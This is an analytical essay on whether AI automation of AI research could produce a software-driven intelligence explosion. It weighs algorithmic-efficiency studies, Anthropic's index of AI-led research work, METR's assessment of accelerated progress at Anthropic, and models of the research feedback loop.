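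WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, showed no acceleration and followed a single straight line. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, so they can't make much use of extra inference compute. A break would also be hard to detect because the data cover only about a year before the reasoning models. Still, the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. That warning is relevant to a software intelligence explosion because WeirdML is at least as close to AI research as a mathematics contest is.

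A likely reason the new trend stayed steep for 21 months, instead of producing one jump, is that reinforcement learning started with a tiny share of training compute and had a lot of room to grow. Josh You (2025) made this argument in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* and predicted that such training might catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as compute in general. The index had shown no slowdown by June 2026. No model in the data up to 1 September had beaten June's record, but GPT-6 Astra came out two days later.

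A company with fixed hardware could also have made part of this jump by moving compute from its main training runs to reinforcement learning. It could do this only once per new method, while that method still used a small share of its compute.

### Gains that depend on scale

The past gains from better software also depended on how much hardware it ran on. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Earlier research had estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold over that period.

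The researchers first replaced the newer parts of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most replacements less than doubled the compute. Replacing all the parts together, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, increased it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate increases would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

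Next they trained transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. The advantage grew between those years because training runs got bigger, without any improvement to the transformer itself.

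| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

(The first version of the paper gave the total as 6,930-fold.) The 2.6-fold remainder works out to 1.09-fold a year, which is the source of the very low figure in Tadepalli's average of efficiency estimates.

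Software could improve by more than 9% a year on fixed hardware, especially if there is a lot of it. If a company had owned 2023's chips all along and had made the same inventions in the same years, it would have got the whole 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small fixed scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain was only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Dividing by staff growth, as Tadepalli does, would give efficiency returns of about 0.86 at the large scale and 0.32 at the small one. Both are below one, but a leading AI company is at the large end.

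Fixed hardware removes the gains that come from old inventions becoming more valuable as training runs grow. Progress then has to come from new inventions, and large ones are rare. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. On this evidence, software progress with fixed hardware would come in large jumps separated by long stretches of small refinements.

Finding the next large invention could also require more compute. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which was wrong partly because they had derived it from small models. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 after training over 400 models, some of them far larger. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention might look unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments and become valuable only in large ones. A company without the compute for many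 large experiments would discard such inventions, which could delay new abilities however many automated researchers it had.

The estimates for 2023 are uncertain because they extrapolate very far from the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters, and because they are sensitive to how steeply the LSTM improves with scale. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, though better training data might account for some of that gap. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or scaffolding, which brought the most recent abilities. R1 and SWE-agent suggest that neither needs much extra training compute once a strong model exists.

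### Whether abilities would keep arriving with fixed hardware

This history can be read optimistically. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter commented that whenever a slowdown seemed near in the past five years, researchers found a new "mini-paradigm". They first scaled up the main training run, then added human feedback, then reinforcement learning environments, then more inference compute. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, although its view of this had changed several times.

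The methods also took little compute, at least for InstructGPT and R1. Small models have since caught up with the large ones that had an ability first. o1's abilities, for example, did not require the hardware that o1 ran on. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 145.0 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, above the 142.7 that o1 had reached 16 months earlier.

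The same commenter doubts that the pattern will last, because many of these methods are approaching diminishing returns. The commenter expects that by the time AI can do AI research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments for every kind of office work. This is a main reason the commenter does not expect an explosion driven by software alone.

Compute also grew throughout the period since 2019, so we can't see whether new abilities would have kept coming without that growth. The 18 months between GPT-4 and o1 were long enough for training compute to increase roughly tenfold. Every new method started from models that would have been unaffordable a few years before, and researchers had more chips for experiments each year. Even the small models that caught up later often learned from the outputs of larger ones.

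The second reading seems right about what the record can establish, but that doesn't mean new abilities would stop arriving. R1 is the best case for the optimists, because DeepSeek matched o1's new ability within four months and at little cost. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the ability was possible, which made it much easier to reproduce than to discover.

By a rough calculation, fixed hardware could more than halve the rate at which new methods arrive. This assumes that a new method arrives each time effective training compute grows by a certain factor. Hardware has contributed 4.5-fold growth a year and algorithms 3.6-fold, or about 16-fold together. Algorithms alone would take 26 months to produce the growth that both produce in 12. AI would therefore have to make algorithmic research about 2.2 times as fast to keep new methods arriving at the old rate, and faster still to increase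 that rate. If algorithms contribute only the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, AI would have to make research about three times as fast.

The pause after GPT-4 shows that compute alone doesn't determine when new abilities arrive. Someone also has to think of the method and recognise that it works. People did both for every jump in the table, though AI wrote some of the code for the later ones. The record therefore contains no case of AI inventing the method that gave its successors a new ability.

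## Which research tasks AI still fails, and how much it already speeds up research

People came up with every method behind the past jumps in AI ability. Research inside AI companies today can partly show how much of that work AI could take over, and the evidence on this has improved a great deal in 2026.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Staff rated the 378 task categories mentioned earlier on a scale from Epoch AI, and the index weights each category by the staff time it takes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results for August 2026.

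| Level | What AI does | Share of research work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About 65% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole job without people, from finding the problem to deploying the solution | 0% |

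The share at AL4 was below 1% in February according to Mint, while Chan and colleagues give 1% for March.

The ratings come from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to rate AI's own work is risky. The index would also understate automation if its weights follow how staff spend their time now, because a task that AI cuts from ten hours of staff time to one would lose most of its weight.

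Tadepalli's model uses a single figure for the share of tasks AI can do, and that figure depends on the level AI has to reach. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research capacity could rise 100-fold if the required level is AL3, 1.8-fold if it is AL4, and not at all if it is AL5.

None of these is quite right, because supervising a task takes some time but usually less than doing it. Suppose a supervisor spends a tenth of the time the task used to take, and someone collaborating with AI spends half. The same research then takes about 45% of the staff time it used to, so the staff get 2.2 times as much done. More than half of the time saved comes from the collaborative work, although the headline figure is the 26% that Claude leads. If Claude led everything, output would rise tenfold, and it could rise further only if people spent less time supervising.

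The speed of the change is more striking than its level, but two measurements are weak evidence of where it is heading. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The date when Claude would lead 90% of the work depends heavily on which simple curve is fitted to the two measurements. An S-curve reaches 90% around January 2027, and a straight line reaches it in September 2027. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining work each month, as Tadepalli assumes, Claude reaches 90% in mid-2029.

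On that last assumption, the share of work that Claude does not lead is falling by about 50% a year. The time-horizon method gave a 92% annual fall in the human-only share. Using 50% in Tadepalli's formula, with his other inputs unchanged, gives capability returns of about 1.0 instead of 3.45. This estimate is crude, and probably too pessimistic if automation follows an S-curve, which starts slowly. But it is based on actual research work, so the capability condition may be much harder to meet than the time horizons imply.

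### Where agents beat researchers

AI does best when someone has already chosen the goal and a way to score the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

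In a more open-ended study from April, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

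AI can contribute ideas as well as carry out those of researchers. When a trial needs little compute and the score is reliable, agents can sometimes find better methods than researchers do. But in research on new abilities, much of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure, and a trial may need a large training run.

### Debugging, writing papers and judging ideas

OpenAI tests its models on research debugging tasks, in which the model has to work out why something went wrong. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of these tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues found in the reports companies publish with their models that AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but has a low success rate on complex debugging.

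A likely reason is that an agent optimising a program gets a new score after every change, while an agent looking for a bug may get no sign of progress until it finds the cause. AI can do some kinds of debugging, though. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to one obscure setting, work that would normally have taken two or three days. It could test one setting at a time and see whether the crash came back.

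Writing a whole paper requires many more decisions that can't be scored. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote papers in two shadow evaluations, which compare AI's work with research that people have done, and the original authors rejected both. According to Chan and colleagues, an earlier automated system had a paper accepted at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. These results are compatible because workshops accept modest work, while the original authors know the subject unusually well and may prefer their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often AI would fail.

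The evidence on research ideas is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI can in some situations predict better than experts which ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with contrasting results. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. Both findings could be right, because a highly rated idea may still fail when someone tries it.

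The trend is clearer in how well models judge the next step in a project already under way. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn in a real research session. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

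Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement from one model to the next is still informative, because every model faced the same moments. What researchers call taste may be several abilities. AI is getting better at choices whose results appear within hours, which provide plenty of training data. It is much less clear whether it is improving at choices that take months or years to prove right.

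### What METR found at Anthropic

Better results on separate tasks do not show how much faster the company's research is progressing overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside attempt to measure that with internal data. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 staff.

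METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

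METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress. If software accounted for 46% of the earlier pace, as Tadepalli assumes, and hardware contributes as much as before, software progress is now about three times as fast. Counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, it is about 2.6 times as fast.

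That is slightly more than the 2.2-fold speed-up that, by the rough calculation from past jumps, would keep new methods arriving at the old rate on fixed hardware. But Anthropic also gained more chips for experiments and for running agents, and some of the software progress may have depended on them. A company whose hardware stopped growing might not get the same speed-up from the same models.

METR notes that progress during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Epoch AI's index gives some reason to doubt this, because its trend sped up by 90% around April 2024, just after METR's baseline begins. On that evidence, the recent doubling followed an earlier speed-up of nearly the same size. If reasoning models caused the earlier speed-up, a new training method can accelerate progress without AI doing much of the research.

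METR's index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are also the tasks agents are best at improving. So the index could have doubled its pace even if harder-to-measure abilities, such as choosing research directions, had not sped up at all. Anthropic might also optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, a concern that *Over eight months of progress in two* raised about the earlier scores of Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz notes that without the unreleased models, one could still argue that there was a jump at Mythos but no lasting change of pace.

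Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. METR also concluded that an earlier public report from Anthropic had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

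Staff told METR that research has sped up mainly because AI assists people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So a lab can roughly double its pace while people still do some of the essential work. We cannot infer from the doubling alone whether the next generation of models will raise the pace again.

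### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer that by asking how much each improvement in AI has to help with research before progress can sustain itself. Their calibration multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per index point} \times \text{index points per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

An algorithm is more efficient, in the sense used here, if it needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. The returns to research are about one, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled. A regression of the Epoch Capabilities Index on training compute gives 6.5 points for each natural log unit of efficiency (a factor of about 2.7), or about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles.

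With returns of one, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. If human staff and hardware are fixed, AI has to supply the whole increase. Those 4.5 points of extra capability must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

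The estimate of what AI adds starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would require a gain of about 12-fold.

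The comparison is slightly mismatched because the researchers were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. A bigger problem is that the fourfold figure may be too high. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and METR's survey of technical workers found 1.4-fold to twofold. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model sped them up as much as 12-fold, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and individuals can work much faster without the company as a whole doing so.

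Labour is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, and compute most of the rest. If labour has a third of the weight, research effort rises by much less than staff output, as the last column of this table shows.

| Gain in staff output over 16 points | Gain per point if labour is all that matters | Gain per point if labour has a third of the weight |
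|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 3% |
| 2-fold | 4% | 1.4% |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.7% |

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argues that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. The last column gives almost the same range, from about 5 times too weak at 3% per point to about 11 times at 1.4%. So his figure is a reasonable description of the past two years, if compute matters as much to research as its share of the cost suggests.

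It is less convincing as a forecast, because an average over 16 points can be low even if the recent rise was steep. Suppose AI raised staff output by only 40% over the first ten points, then to four times its original level over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last six would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold if labour is all that matters. If labour had only a third of the weight, the gain would be about 6%, still below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, and say that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

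The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an estimate that covers only the main training run. One estimate for the whole development process, including later training, is tenfold a year. At that rate, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than the calibration assumes, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

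Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also disagree about how much a company's overall progress speeds up when its staff become more productive. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's view that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what Anthropic had observed. Redwood guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. If these relationships hold at smaller gains too, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30% on Anthropic's view and 80% on Redwood's.

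METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI has raised the overall pace by about 70%. But AI may have been helping staff more by October than in March, so the comparison is rough. If Redwood is right, a modest further gain in what AI can do for researchers would matter much more than Anthropic's original estimate implied.

### Whether the remaining work will stay human

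The calibration represents AI's contribution as a single number that rises with the index. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that people will keep doing the unspecified work between tasks, which would make that number much less useful. For example, a researcher might notice an odd result in one experiment, realise that it undermines another team's plan, and persuade both teams to change course. Nobody would have listed this as a task beforehand, so a benchmark would not include it, and even an index with 378 categories might miss it.

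So far, no category of Anthropic's research has reached AL5, the only level at which AI finds the problem itself. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most staff said they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work, even though they used Claude constantly. The agents that beat two researchers in the April study worked on a problem that people had already defined.

It is much less certain that humans will keep doing this work. AI's success rate on the most open-ended coding work at Anthropic, where the engineer often does not know what the answer looks like, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A Claude model judged success, so the 76% figure may be too high, but such a large rise is hard to dismiss.

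An AI that can do longer tasks also does some of the work of connecting shorter ones. If a project consists of 20 one-day tasks, people have to connect them 19 times, but if AI can handle five-day tasks, the same project has four tasks and people make only three connections. Narayanan could still be right that those three are the hardest, and Anthropic's report that Claude still falls well short at choosing goals somewhat supports this.

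Even if Narayanan is right, research could speed up a lot. Suppose the work between tasks takes 10% of staff time and AI does everything else at almost no cost. Research capacity could then rise up to tenfold if tasks combine in fixed proportions, or up to 100-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The work left to humans would prevent any further rise. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to a sustained explosion than to a few years of very fast progress.

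Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects automation soon and thinks it will compress years of progress into a much shorter time. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic has already made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Most forecasters expected this to take longer. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. If the index is a fair guide, progress has already accelerated 1.9-fold, which is more than halfway to tripling on a logarithmic scale.

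An argument from Anthropic would support Patel even if AI never learns to choose research directions well. Major new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting directions is only a few percent of the work, people can concentrate on that while AI does the rest. If that share is 5%, progress could become about 6 to 36 times as fast for the same two elasticities, after the usual allowance for duplicated effort.

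However, this assumes that a few people can direct a vastly larger research effort without their judgement getting worse, and that there are enough chips for the experiments. It also underestimates how much a rare idea can contribute. The transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, even though inventing it took a tiny share of researchers' time. If AI cannot find such ideas, faster incremental work could use up the improvements available within the current approach, as in the apple-picking model.

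Patel's expectation that automation is near has better support than his expectation about how much it will speed up research. Todd's extrapolation points to late 2027, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative trends that suggest AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. But AI may be able to complete long projects before it has every ability that automating research requires. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce good judgement about which problems to work on.

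Chan and colleagues take the more cautious view that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They base this on a model by Davidson and colleagues that includes hardware research, so the support does not carry over directly to a software-only loop. Tadepalli's capability condition is a similar claim about software alone, but according to the Anthropic index, the speed of automation is close to the borderline.

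Missing data are the main obstacle to settling whether missing abilities limit an intelligence explosion. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, but the total could keep rising while a few categories don't improve. Ratings for each of the 378 categories, repeated over several generations of models, would show which kinds of work AI keeps failing to take over and how much staff time they need. If those categories shrank with each generation, missing abilities would look like a delay. If the same ones stayed at AL3 or below while the others reached AL4, they would be strong candidates for the tasks that stop the acceleration.
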